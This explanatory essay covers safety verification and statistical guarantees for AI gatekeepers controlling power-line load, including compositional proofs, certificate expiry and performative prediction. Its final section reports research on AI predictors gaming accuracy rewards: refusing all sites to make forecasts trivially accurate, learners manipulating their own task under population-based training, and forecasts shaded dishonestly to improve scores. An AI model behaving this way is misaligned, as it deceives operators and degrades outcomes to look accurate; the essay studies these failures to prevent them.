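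They argued that the two forms allow the same working systems. A component could exploit the looser form only by predicting that its surroundings would misbehave, and it cannot predict surroundings it does not control. This is reasonable for a computer chip, but less so for ten operators with forecasting software. If they expect an overload at five o'clock, they may all start at two minutes to five to finish some work first. Their rush causes the overload, which excuses the rush under the looser form. An agreement with operators should therefore use the stricter form, so that forecasting an overload does not release them from their obligations.

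Even the stricter form does not make anyone comply. Abadi and Lamport stress that assuming something about a system's surroundings does not constrain them, just as a keyboard's designer can assume that nobody presses two keys at once but cannot prevent it. Operators may start early if it is profitable, whatever the agreement requires. A switch that lets only one site start each minute would be more dependable than their promise.

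Engineers may also fail to find a circular proof for a safe system. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, published in 2000, found that several circular rules cannot prove every true property of a combined system. It also gave a new rule that can, and showed how to convert circular proofs of this kind efficiently into ordinary ones and back. Circularity is therefore no reason to distrust a proof if the rule it uses is sound.

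### From local proofs to a proof of the whole

Participants at the Safeguarded AI programme's first workshop asked whether proofs about components could yield a safety proof for the whole system. One answer comes from research that ARIA funded. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, start with a component that has a state *s*, receives an input *i*, moves to a new state *u*(*s*, *i*), and shows the outside world *v*(*s*). To certify it, engineers prove that

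- if *s* is safe and *i* meets the component's assumptions, then *u*(*s*, *i*) is safe;
- if *s* is safe, then *v*(*s*) meets the component's promise.

They then check that the guarantees of all the components, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply the assumptions about each component's inputs. If so, the combined system is safe too.

This description includes the delay that makes circular reasoning valid, because a component's output depends only on its present state and an input can affect only the next state. The description fits a gatekeeper that publishes a verdict each minute and operators who react in the following minute. It fits a market in which bids and prices settle in the same instant only if the modeller can divide the process into steps.

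### Small gains

Firms respond a little to a small price change and more to a large one, so promises that people either keep or break describe this behaviour crudely. The *small-gain theorem*, a standard result in control theory, covers such graded responses.

Say the gatekeeper raises the price by at most £0.30 for each megawatt of unexpected load, and the sites change their load by at most 2.5 MW for each £1. Let *y* be the largest deviation of the load from its normal level, *p* the largest deviation of the price, and *d* the largest disturbance from outside, such as a cold spell. Then

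*p* ≤ 0.3*y* and *y* ≤ 2.5*p* + *d*.

Substituting the first inequality into the second gives *y* ≤ 0.75*y* + *d*, and so

*y* ≤ *d*/(1 − 0.75) = 4*d*.

A disturbance of 4 MW can therefore move the load by at most 16 MW. The 0.75 is the product of the two bounds, and the argument works whenever that product is below 1. This product is a form of the loop gain that determined whether repeated forecasts settled.

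The engineers still have to compare the theorem's bound with the line's limit. If the load is normally 90 MW, a deviation of 16 MW could overload the line. Keeping the deviation within 10 MW requires a product of at most 0.6, which means raising the price by at most £0.24 per megawatt.

Because these bounds apply to the largest deviations over the whole period, the result holds however late the sites respond. The result doesn't apply to the earlier example, where delay caused serious overshooting, because that gatekeeper raised the price every 15 minutes for as long as the overload lasted. Even a small overload could eventually produce an enormous price, so no finite number could replace the 0.3.

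The theorem can also reject a safe system, because it considers only the size of each response. A price rise that reduces an overload counts the same as one that makes it worse. *Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis* (Ponomarev, 2026) also uses *phase*, the timing of one oscillation relative to another. The method carries bounds on size and phase through components connected in a row, side by side or in a loop, so it can prove some systems stable that a test based on phase alone could not. Other researchers have applied the combined approach to large electrical grids. Ponomarev's method applies only to linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the output, so it suits electrical equipment better than firms with price thresholds.

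*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, published in July 2026, includes a version of the small-gain theorem written in the proof-checking language Lean. It drops the common assumption that the equations for the loop have a well-defined solution, so it can bound every solution that exists without proving that there is one. This matters for the ten identical sites, whose load is easy to bound because it always lies between 70 and 120 MW, even though no published forecast is consistent with their response.

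### Lyapunov functions and slack

A *Lyapunov function* measures how far a system is from where it should settle. *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (July 2026) explains that it resembles energy and that engineers can use it to establish stability without solving the equations of motion. If the function's value never increases, a system that starts below some level stays below it. Ammann calls Lyapunov functions the standard example of a certificate that is hard to find but much easier to check, which makes them suitable for an AI to search for.

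A gatekeeper and its operators affect each other, so neither has a quantity that falls by itself. Capucci and Myers let the quantity rise when a component's inputs are large, but require it to fall towards zero when they are small. The inputs that a component can withstand then serve as its assumption, and a bound on what it passes on to others serves as its guarantee.

A simple example shows what happens when two components meet. Let *x* measure how far the gatekeeper's price is from its settled level, and *y* how far the sites' load is from its own. In suitable units, each would shrink by itself at a rate of 1 per hour, but each also disturbs the other:

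- *x* changes at a rate of at most −*x* + 0.3*y*;
- *y* changes at a rate of at most −*y* + 0.5*x*.

The sum *V* = *x* + *y* changes at a rate of at most −0.5*x* − 0.7*y*, which is no more than −0.5*V*. The disturbances cancel half of the natural rate of decline, so *V* falls by at least half every 1.4 hours.

Capucci and Myers call the part used up *slack*. The slacks add up as engineers connect more certified components, and the certificate holds only if some of the original decline remains. If a link to a neighbouring gatekeeper used another 0.4, the certificate would still hold with 0.1 left, but it would fail if the link used 0.6.

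A system can be stable even when a certificate fails. Suppose the sites react more strongly to the price, so that 0.5*x* becomes 1.2*x*. The total *x* + *y* can now rise. But 2*x* + *y* changes at a rate of at most −0.8*x* − 0.4*y*, which is −0.4 times its own value, so the system is still stable. Suitable weights exist as long as the product of the two disturbance coefficients, here 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36, is below 1, as in the small-gain theorem.

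The paper develops the algebra for combining such proofs and leaves practical tools to future work. Its results on Lyapunov functions also require the system to change smoothly, but a site adds 5 MW at once when it switches on. Reflexivity adds another difficulty because each function measures the distance from one settled state. If a new policy changes what operators do, the system may settle in a different state, and a certificate that it approaches the old one is then of little use.

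### When a certificate stops being valid

A certificate covers only the policy and the world model that the verifier examined, and a gatekeeper's world model includes an assumption about how operators respond. If the policy or the operators' response changes, the certificate may no longer apply.

The small-gain example shows how quickly a guarantee can weaken. With a price response of £0.24 per megawatt and a disturbance of 4 MW, the possible deviation depends on the sites:

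| Largest response of the sites (MW per £1) | Product of the bounds | Largest possible deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 10 MW |
| 3 | 0.72 | 14 MW |
| 4 | 0.96 | 100 MW |

The response could rise from 2.5 to 4 during a mild spring without the load passing 95 MW, so a runtime monitor that tracks only the load would raise no alarm. The monitor needs to measure the response itself, for instance through the small random price variations described earlier, but this can take weeks to give a clear result.

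Giving the certificate an expiry date allows for the time that measurement takes. Suppose the certificate assumes a response of at most 2.5 MW per £1, and the latest measurements put it no higher than 2.0. If installers can add batteries only fast enough to raise the response by 0.1 a month, the assumption is safe for five months. If re-verification takes a month, engineers must start it by the end of the fourth. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed such time limits, and add that a guarantee covering a shorter period is easier to verify.

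The five-month figure holds only if batteries are the main source of change. If all ten operators use the same control software, an update could double their response overnight. The gatekeeper could require notice of updates, or each site's equipment could limit how quickly its load changes.

Changing the policy can invalidate the certificate even when the new policy looks more cautious. If the gatekeeper cuts its price response to £0.20 per megawatt and the sites respond as before, the product falls from 0.6 to 0.5. But steadier prices are easier to plan around, so more sites may start to follow them. If their response rises to 4 MW per £1, the product becomes 0.8 and the possible deviation doubles from 10 to 20 MW. The new policy therefore needs a new assumption about how sites respond, as well as a new proof.

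The load must also be within the limit when a new policy replaces an old one, as the circular proof required when the promises took effect. If the old policy allowed operators to start two sites at a time, some may keep doing so for a few days after the rule changes. The gatekeeper could use switches to enforce the new rule until they have adjusted.

### Switching to the backup

When the monitor detects that an assumption has failed, a backup policy takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that some systems cannot simply stop. A self-driving car on a motorway needs a backup that brings it to a safe state, and a power line needs one that does not disconnect a hospital.

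The switch to the backup is also reflexive, because operators respond to the prospect of a switch as well as to the switch itself. Suppose the backup allows no new starts for four hours. An operator can save £100 by waiting an hour for cheaper power to start a job, but loses £300 if the backup takes over first. The operator should start the job immediately if the chance of a switch in that hour is above 25%.

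If the gatekeeper warns of a 30% chance of a switch to the backup, every waiting operator immediately asks to start. They rush to use power as depositors rush to withdraw money in a bank run. The monitor has never seen such a burst of requests, so it activates the backup, and the warning has helped cause the switch. If the gatekeeper had warned of a 20% chance, the operators would all have waited.

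Some firms might also gain from a switch to the backup. If the backup lets running sites continue, those sites keep their power while competitors wait, so a firm that runs one could try to trigger the switch by sending strange requests. Another risk is that every postponed site may ask to start at once when the four hours end. An expiry date can cause a similar surge if operators expect stricter limits afterwards and hurry to finish their work first.

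Engineers therefore have to verify the main policy, monitor and backup together, including the rules for switching to the backup and back. A backup that relies on operators to behave as they normally do is unlikely to work, because it takes over when conditions are no longer normal. If it can instead use switches to disconnect sites within seconds, a rush of requests cannot overload the line. Sharing the remaining capacity equally would give firms less reason to trigger the backup, and letting sites reconnect a few at a time would prevent a surge.

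### Errors in the world model

A proof about the model does not cover errors in the model itself. For these, Dalrymple and colleagues offer the bound described earlier, (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, where *ε* is the maximum chance of an error at each of *n* steps. The bound is cautious in one respect, because it counts every error as a violation, although many would do no damage.

The formula understates the risk from operators who search for weaknesses. Suppose there are 10,000 possible patterns of requests, one of which exposes an error in the model. An operator tries a different pattern every half hour, in random order. The chance of finding the error in any given half hour is one in 10,000, so the formula gives a 37% chance that the error is still undiscovered after 10,000 attempts. But by then, just under seven months in, the operator has tried every pattern and is certain to have found the error.

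The formula went wrong because the attempts are not independent. Each failure leaves fewer patterns to try, so the chance of success on the next attempt rises. For the bound to hold, *ε* must limit the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened so far. A long record without errors is much less reassuring when someone is looking for errors than when they arise by accident.

The value of *ε* can also depend on the policy *π*. The probability of avoiding an error then becomes at least

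(1 − *ε*(*π*₁)) × (1 − *ε*(*π*₂)) × … × (1 − *ε*(*πₙ*)),

where *πₜ* is the policy in force at step *t*. Take the same gatekeeper as before, with its 17,520 half-hourly decisions a year. If *ε* is one in 100 million while it admits six sites, the chance of an error is below 0.02% a year. If admitting a seventh raises *ε* to one in 100,000, the limit becomes 16%. Making the change halfway through the year would give about 8.4%, nearly all of it from the second half. A single figure for *ε* is valid only if it covers the worst policy the gatekeeper might adopt.

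Searching for the best policy makes the problem worse. Suppose engineers have 1,000 candidate policies, and the model wrongly makes ten dangerous ones look both safe and unusually cheap. A policy chosen at random has a 1% chance of being one of the ten, but a search for the cheapest policy that passes verification will almost certainly choose one of them, even if the model is right about the other 990. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking the chosen policy against a separately built model that was not used in the search.

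Even if the policy stays the same, *ε* may grow as operators learn. If it starts at one in 100 million and doubles every month, the limit on the chance of an error passes one in 10,000 after about three months, and reaches about 0.09% after six months and 5.8% after a year. A certificate with a target of one in 10,000 would therefore have to expire within about three months. Renewing it would help only if engineers first checked how operators had changed and corrected the model, because rerunning the proof on the same model would not reduce *ε*.

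## Statistical guarantees when each new policy changes the data

The proofs so far have relied on numbers that must be measured, such as the largest disturbance a line will face. Engineers without a good theory of how large a forecast's errors can be may still be able to bound the next error from past ones. *Conformal prediction* does this with very few assumptions, but one is that the next case comes from the same source as the past cases. That stops being true when the gatekeeper changes its policy and operators respond.

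### Conformal prediction in four steps

Suppose the gatekeeper for the 100 MW line has kept its policy fixed and recorded how far the load was from the forecast in each of 99 past hours. It needs a margin that will cover the next hour's error with 90% probability.

1. It sorts the 99 errors by size.
2. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in that order.
3. The next error therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error.
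4. If the 90th smallest error was 6 MW, the margin is 6 MW, and a forecast of 92 MW gives an upper limit of 98 MW.

With *N* past errors and an allowed failure rate of *α*, the gatekeeper sets its margin to the *k*th smallest error, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up. This works for any error distribution and any forecast quality, although a poor forecast will need a wide margin. It requires *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the hours, including the next one, must leave the probabilities unchanged.

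The 90% target is also an average over all hours. If one hour in ten is hot, a margin that holds in every mild hour and fails in every hot one still meets it.

### Calibrated for the previous policy

Suppose the gatekeeper recorded its 99 errors while it admitted three sites, and now uses the 6 MW margin to admit two more. Five sites that can start and stop at any time are harder to predict than three, so errors of 10 MW may become common. The 6 MW margin was right for the old policy of admitting three sites. The gatekeeper could collect new errors and widen the margin to 10 MW, but then it would have to admit fewer sites, and the errors would change again.

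*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) defines calibration relative to one closed-loop distribution, the mix of situations and outcomes that arises while a particular controller is running. The method lets engineers reuse a calibration when the mix of situations changes in a way they have specified, such as more hot afternoons, provided the outcomes in each situation keep the same probabilities. If sites behave differently on hot afternoons because the policy has changed, the guarantee does not apply.

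Preciado also shows that errors can cancel on average and still mislead a controller. Suppose forecasts are 5 MW too low in half of all hours and 5 MW too high in the other half. The average error is zero, but a gatekeeper that admits extra sites only when the forecast is too low underestimates the load by 5 MW every time it admits one.

One way to deal with a changing policy is to recalibrate after every change. In *Distribution-Free Guarantees for Systems with Decision-Dependent Noise*, Zhang, Ratliff and Dong (2024) measure the disturbances under the current control and build a range that contains them with a chosen probability. They then pick the control that performs best in the worst case within that range, and measure again. They prove that this cycle approaches a nearly optimal control if, among other conditions, the disturbances change gradually enough with the control. In *Wasserstein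 Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026) prove a similar result for models retrained against the worst-case data distribution close to a limited sample.

Until the cycle of Zhang and colleagues settles, each range describes the disturbances under the previous control, so the new control has no guarantee on its first run. The cycle starts with the control that would be best if there were no disturbances, which would be risky on a power line.

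### A margin wide enough for the next policy

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) makes the margin wide enough for the next policy before that policy runs. Its main example is a self-driving car passing a pedestrian. The car forecasts the pedestrian's path and plans a route that is safe as long as the pedestrian stays within a margin of *r* metres around that path. A narrower margin allows a more direct route, but the pedestrian may react when the car passes closer.

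The car starts with a margin known to be safe. In each episode, it drives the same plan many times and records how far the pedestrian strays from the forecast in each run. Conformal prediction uses these records to calculate *q*, a margin wide enough for that plan. The next margin must also cover any extra deviation that changing the plan could cause.

That extra deviation depends on the new plan, which depends on the new margin, which is what the car is trying to calculate. Two bounds solve the problem. One limits how far a change of plan can move the pedestrian's path, and the other limits how much a change of margin can alter the plan. Their product, *κ*, is the most that the path can move for each metre by which the margin changes, so it is another form of loop gain. The new margin *r*′ then has to satisfy

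*r*′ ≥ *q* + *κ*|*r*′ − *r*|.

If *κ* is below 1, the smallest solution is

*r*′ = (*q* + *κr*)/(1 + *κ*) when *q* ≤ *r*, and

*r*′ = (*q* − *κr*)/(1 − *κ*) when *q* > *r*.

Suppose the margin is 2 metres, *κ* is 0.25, and the runs show that 0.8 metres would have been enough. The new margin is (0.8 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.04 metres. Narrowing the margin from 2 metres to 1.04 metres could move the pedestrian's path by up to 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 metres, and 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04.

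When *q* is larger than the current margin, the car has to widen the margin, and this step requires *κ* to be below 1. At *κ* = 1, every extra metre of margin could cause another metre of deviation, so no margin would be certain to cover the deviation.

In the tests, each new plan was guaranteed to be safe in at least 90% of runs, with at most a 5% chance that unlucky calibration data would make the guarantee fail. To meet the 5% limit, the method uses the 939th smallest of 1,000 past errors instead of the 901st, which basic conformal prediction would use. The limit applies to each episode separately, so over 20 episodes the risks could add up to 100%. A limit of 0.25% per episode would keep the total to at most 5%, and would only require using the 955th smallest error.

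This guarantee holds for any *κ* below 1, but the margin might keep moving. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the margin settles if *κ* is below 1/3 and a consistent margin exists. Each episode multiplies the distance from the consistent margin by at most 2*κ*/(1 − *κ*). This factor is 0.67 at *κ* = 0.25 and reaches 1 at *κ* = 1/3. With sampling errors of at most 1 cm in *q*, the margin ends up within 1/(1 − 3*κ*) cm of the consistent value, or 4 cm at *κ* = 0.25.

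The limit of 1/3 is there because the margin may have to widen. If the margin starts too wide and only narrows, the factor is at most 2*κ*/(1 + *κ*), which is below 1 whenever *κ* is below 1.

### The car and the quadcopters

In the simulated car test, the pedestrian moves away as the car approaches. The researchers deliberately left this reaction out of the forecast. With 1,000 runs per episode, the margin shrank from its wide starting value to about 0.78 units of distance and stayed there. Coverage, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed within the margin, held at the 90% target throughout.

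Three simpler rules failed. One recalibrated after every episode but used *q* as the next margin, with no allowance for the change of plan. Its coverage dropped to near zero in the early episodes and recovered only when the margin stopped changing. The other two never updated their calibration, and one of them was calibrated on runs in which the pedestrian ignored the car. Their margins were about 0.54, and their coverage also fell to near zero. These prediction failures were not necessarily collisions, because a pedestrian who steps back from the car can leave the predicted area safely.

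The second test simulated a quadcopter flying among five others, with 200 runs per episode and *κ* set to 0.6. The margin started at 8 metres. The first runs gave a *q* of 1.31 metres, so the next margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. After five updates, the margin was about 1.02 metres. The convergence theorem does not cover a *κ* of 0.6, but a margin that mostly narrows can still settle.

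All four rules in this test, including the simpler ones, avoided every collision. The other quadcopters had trained among partners that also avoided collisions, so they behaved in much the same way whatever margin the first one used. The test is therefore weak evidence that the correction is necessary. It does suggest that the correction need not hold the quadcopter back much, since the quadcopter using the corrected rule ended with the narrowest margin and made the most progress towards its goal.

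### Relaxing a threshold in safe steps

Many gatekeepers could have a single setting for caution, such as the predicted risk above which a request goes to a human. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to relax such a setting gradually while keeping the average loss within a limit *α*.

Let *λ* be the setting, with higher values more cautious and no loss at all at the highest. The decision-maker starts there, collects a batch of cases, and looks for the lowest new setting *λ*′ that satisfies

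(average loss at *λ*′ on the present data) + *c* + *τ*(*λ* − *λ*′) ≤ *α*.

The term *c* allows for sampling error, and the last term allows for people's response to the change. The guarantee requires *τ* to be at least *γ*, the largest increase in average loss that this response can cause per unit change in *λ*. The decision-maker then deploys *λ*′, collects new data and repeats the calculation until the steps become very small.

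Suppose a lender automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk of default is at most 1 − *λ*, and sends the rest to a human. It starts at *λ* = 1 with a limit of 0.3, *c* = 0.03 and *τ* = 1.5. If the data shows no defaults among applicants with a predicted risk of up to 18%, the lender can lower *λ* to 0.82, because 0.03 + 1.5 × 0.18 = 0.3. It has to see how applicants respond to 0.82 before it lowers *λ* again.

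This guarantee covers the whole sequence at once, unlike the car's. With a chosen probability, the average loss stays within the limit at every setting, and the last setting brings it close to the limit, so the method does not stop while still far too cautious. Li and colleagues achieve this by dividing the allowed chance of error across the maximum number of rounds the method could take.

Li and colleagues tested it on real credit records with simulated responses, using 2,000 applicants per round. The sample had roughly equal numbers of people who did and did not fall seriously behind on payments. Applicants who could get automatic approval by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 did so. Because Li and colleagues had written this response rule themselves, they could calculate that *γ* was at most 1.38, but a real lender would have to estimate it.

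The loss stayed within the limit of 0.3 for every *τ* above 1.38, and also for some values below it, including 0.5. At *τ* = 1 and *τ* = 2, almost no runs missed the target range, although the guarantee allowed one in ten to miss it. The calculated bound was evidently higher than this response required. A larger *τ* is more cautious, but it means smaller steps and therefore more rounds. The limit was very loose, because up to 30% of all applicants could have been automatically approved and then fallen behind.

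A second test used the records' real proportions, in which 6.4% of applicants fell behind, and limited the average loss among the worst tenth of cases. It needed 10,000 applicants per round because the 93.6% who caused no loss gave little information about where to set *λ*. Focusing on the worst tenth also multiplied the required *τ* by ten, from 0.205 to 2.05.

### Data needs once the system has settled

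Both methods protect a system while its policy is changing. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study what is needed for valid predictions once retraining no longer changes the policy.

They measure the response by a sensitivity *L*. If two forecasting rules are a distance *d* apart, the probability of any event differs by at most *Ld* between them. In their lending example, *L* is the effect of a loan on the chance of repayment, multiplied by the density of applicants near the cut-off. If a loan changes that chance by 0.3 and the density there is twice what it would be if applicants were spread evenly, *L* is 0.6.

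When *L* is below 1, the procedure is to retrain until the policy has nearly settled, freeze it, and calibrate on a fresh sample. If the frozen policy is within *ε* of the stable one, coverage at the stable policy is at most *Lε* below the target. With *L* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.04, a 90% guarantee becomes 88%.

Getting that close takes more data as the response grows stronger. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that the data needed for a given accuracy grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − *L*)², whatever method the forecaster uses. One of their two methods matches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the loss is smooth and strongly convex. The other requires neither condition, but the data it needs grows as 1/(1 − *L*)³.

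| *L* | Data needed at the best rate, relative to *L* = 0 | Data needed without smoothness and strong convexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 8 times |
| 0.7 | 11 times | 37 times |
| 0.9 | 100 times | 1,000 times |

To see where the square comes from, imagine two networks in which an event has probability *a* + *Lθ* when the published forecast is *θ*. Both have *L* = 0.9, but *a* is 0.08 in the first and 0.09 in the second. Under any given forecast, the two probabilities differ by one percentage point, which takes thousands of observations to detect. But the consistent forecasts, *a*/(1 − *L*), are 80% and 90%, so a forecaster who predicts the event and promises to be right 85% of the time keeps that promise only in the second network. Because feedback turns a one-point difference into a ten-point one, the forecaster has to measure probabilities ten times as precisely as they would without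 feedback, which takes a hundred times as much data.

Their simulations fit this pattern for values of *L* up to 0.7. Coming within two percentage points of the target took about 107/(1 − *L*)² + 97 samples, which is roughly 200 at *L* = 0 and 525 at *L* = 0.5. The increase is less than fourfold because of the constant 97. The hundredfold figure for *L* = 0.9 comes from the theory alone.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also ran a test based on the same credit records that Li and colleagues used. Prediction ranges calibrated on pre-deployment data fell well below 90% coverage as applicants manipulated their features more. Retraining and then recalibrating kept coverage close to 90%, but with wider ranges.

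### The threshold at *L* = 1

Once *L* reaches 1, no method can guarantee both the chosen coverage and an informative prediction in every environment. An uninformative prediction, such as "the line will either overload or not", rules nothing out. The proof uses two environments in which the forecast is the probability *θ* of some event.

1. In the first environment, the event happens with probability *θ* + *ε*, up to a maximum of 1 − *ε*. In the second, it happens with probability *θ* − *ε*, down to a minimum of *ε*.
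2. The only consistent forecast is 1 − *ε* in the first environment and *ε* in the second. Once forecasts have settled, the event almost always happens in the first and almost never in the second.
3. Under any one forecast, the two probabilities differ by at most 2*ε*. However many observations the forecaster has, some *ε* is small enough to make the environments impossible to tell apart reliably.
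4. The only informative predictions are that the event will happen and that it won't. Each is valid in one environment and nearly always wrong in the other, so a forecaster who cannot tell them apart cannot guarantee either.

The paper's abstract gives this result only for *L* above 1, but the theorem also covers *L* = 1, the value used in the proof. The proof extends to larger values because *L* is an upper limit on the response, so an environment that satisfies a limit of 1 also satisfies any higher limit.

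This is a worst-case result. Every method fails in some environment, but a particular network with a strong response may still be easy to predict. For example, the load on the line serving the ten flexible sites stays between 70 and 120 MW however sharply they react. *L* also depends on units, like the sensitivity in the retraining theorem, so the threshold is 1 only because the forecast in the proof is a probability.

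The two environments in the proof would also take a long time to settle. If the forecaster has 1,000 observations, *ε* could be one in 100,000. Each round of retraining would then move the forecast by a thousandth of a percentage point, so getting from 50% to the stable point would take about 50,000 rounds, or 137 years of daily retraining. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee about that stable point. Once operators have adjusted to a frozen policy, a gatekeeper can still calibrate its predictions for that policy, whatever *L* is.

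The theorem is also compatible with Perdomo's result that some randomised forecaster is correct on average for any response. A forecast of 50% can be correct on average without ruling out either outcome.

When *L* is 1 or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro advise weakening the feedback instead of collecting more data. A gatekeeper might do this by replacing a sharp approval cut-off with limits that tighten gradually.

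### Conditions for use on a power network

These methods need many comparable episodes. The simulated car drove each plan 1,000 times past a pedestrian who had no memory of earlier runs. If a gatekeeper treated each day as an episode, 1,000 runs would take almost three years, and the sites would have changed by then. Hourly episodes would be quicker, but neighbouring hours share weather, so they provide less information than independent ones. A thousand similar streets with electric cars could supply many episodes in a day, though a cold spell would affect them all at once.

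All three guarantees assume that the data depends only on the current policy, but the same ten firms use the line every day, and their behaviour reflects what they learned from earlier policies. After each change, the gatekeeper would have to wait for that behaviour to settle before collecting data. The car's method also requires a complete plan before each run, so it suits a day-ahead schedule better than a gatekeeper that answers requests as they arrive.

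The gatekeeper needs a safe policy to start from, such as the enforced cap of six sites on the 100 MW line with 70 MW of firm load. The method of Li and colleagues also requires that more caution never increases the loss. The line that needs at least 80 MW of load does not meet this condition, because refusing every request would be unsafe.

Engineers must also bound the response, either by measuring it or by enforcing limits on it. If the true response exceeds the bound, the guarantee no longer holds. Ten identical sites have no useful bound because they all switch at once.

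Finally, failures have to happen often enough to be counted. The car and quadcopter tests allowed failure in 10% of runs, whereas a safety specification for a power line might allow an overload in one year out of ten thousand. The table shows the minimum number of past cases each method needs to calculate a margin.

| Allowed chance of failure per case | Basic conformal prediction | Conformal prediction with 95% confidence in the margin | Formula used by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, also with 95% confidence |
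|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 150 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | about 30,000 | about 150 million |

If the specification sets an annual limit, each year of operation is one case, and no grid will ever run under one policy for enough years to support a statistical guarantee.

Conformal prediction is more useful for frequent failures that do little harm, such as a load exceeding its predicted range. Suppose this happens in at most one hour in ten, and a switch then disconnects enough sites to prevent an overload but fails once in 100,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the line overloads in at most one hour in a million. A few hundred comparable hours could support the one-in-ten limit, and engineers can establish the switch's failure rate by testing switches.

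## Whether a gatekeeper should use its influence

Once engineers include the operators' response in the world model, the gatekeeper can predict the outcomes of its decisions and choose between those outcomes. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe this dilemma for AI predictors in general. A predictor risks systematic error if it ignores its own influence, but taking that influence into account may give it an incentive to pick self-fulfilling outputs.

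### A line that is easy to predict

Suppose the 100 MW line carries a steady 70 MW of firm load, and engineers reward the gatekeeper only for keeping the squared error of its load forecast small. Each site it admits runs half the time, independently of the others. With *n* sites admitted, the best forecast is 70 + 2.5*n* MW, and its average squared error is 6.25*n*.

Six sites give an average squared error of 37.5, a typical miss of about 6 MW. With no sites, the load is 70 MW every hour and the error is zero. A gatekeeper that chose its verdicts to minimise this error would therefore refuse every site, and its records would show perfect forecasts and no overloads. Adding a bonus for each admitted site does not remove the problem, because the designers still have to decide how much predictability to give up to supply more electricity. With a bonus of 6 points, the gatekeeper would still refuse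 every site, and with 7 it would admit as many as the safety limit allowed.

Training can produce this kind of shortcut even if nobody builds a model of the gatekeeper's influence. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had programs predict two random numbers that each averaged zero. The best forecast was always zero, but a program could make a worse forecast now to make later ones easier, because forecasting more than 0.5 for one number made the other less variable at the next step.

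Ordinary training almost never produced this behaviour, but population-based training often did. It runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had made their own task easier tended to be among the best, so they were copied. Both methods used the same measure of accuracy and differed only in how they selected learners. In a simulated news service, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests faster and drove some types of reader away sooner.

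Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any change it made. This mostly worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

The selection used in these toy experiments resembles ordinary engineering practice. A system operator that tries 20 versions of a gatekeeper in 20 regions, and keeps those with the best forecasts, will favour any that happen to refuse erratic sites. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, names economic competition as another such selection pressure. Buyers who choose gatekeepers by their forecasting record could have the same effect without training anything.

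### Why accuracy scores do not reward honesty

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring forecasts so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The usual proofs assume that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

A forecast that the backup policy will take over tonight shows what goes wrong. Operators rush to start before the switch, so a higher forecast makes the switch more likely. Let the actual chance be 22.5% plus a quarter of the forecast, which makes 30% the only consistent forecast. The quadratic rule charges the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome, which is 1 if the switch happens and 0 if it does not. If the actual chance is *q*, the average penalty is

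(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term measures the forecast's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is.

| Forecast | Actual chance | Error | Unpredictability | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 20% | 27.5% | 0.0056 | 0.1994 | 0.2050 |

The forecaster gets its best expected score by announcing a 20% risk while expecting 27.5%. The lower figure calms some operators, which makes the outcome slightly easier to predict, and this improves the score more than the error reduces it. A control room that prepared for a 20% risk would be underprepared.

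Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper rule fails in some case like this, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never consistent. The error shrinks as the forecast's influence shrinks. Under the quadratic rule with two outcomes, the error is at most the slope of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%. Here the bound is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 percentage points, which equals the error in the table.

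For two outcomes, they also constructed proper scoring rules that make the error as small as anyone likes, but these rules require extremely uneven penalties. If the actual probability can move by one percentage point for each point the forecast moves, and the allowed error is 0.01, the penalty for a mistake near two thirds has to be about 130,000 times as large as for the same mistake near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

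*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a score can penalise the error alone. One outcome is not enough to estimate this penalty, but if two independent outcomes *y*₁ and *y*₂ follow the same forecast, the product (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂) averages (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster in the example would then score best by forecasting 30%. Two similar regions could supply the two outcomes, but the outcomes would not be independent if the same storm hit both.

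Even a perfect penalty for error leaves a choice when more than one forecast would come true. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. A penalty for error alone is the same for all three, because each is accurate. The expected quadratic penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecast that leaves the bank likely to survive scores the same as one that leaves it likely to fail.

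### Optimising over the effects

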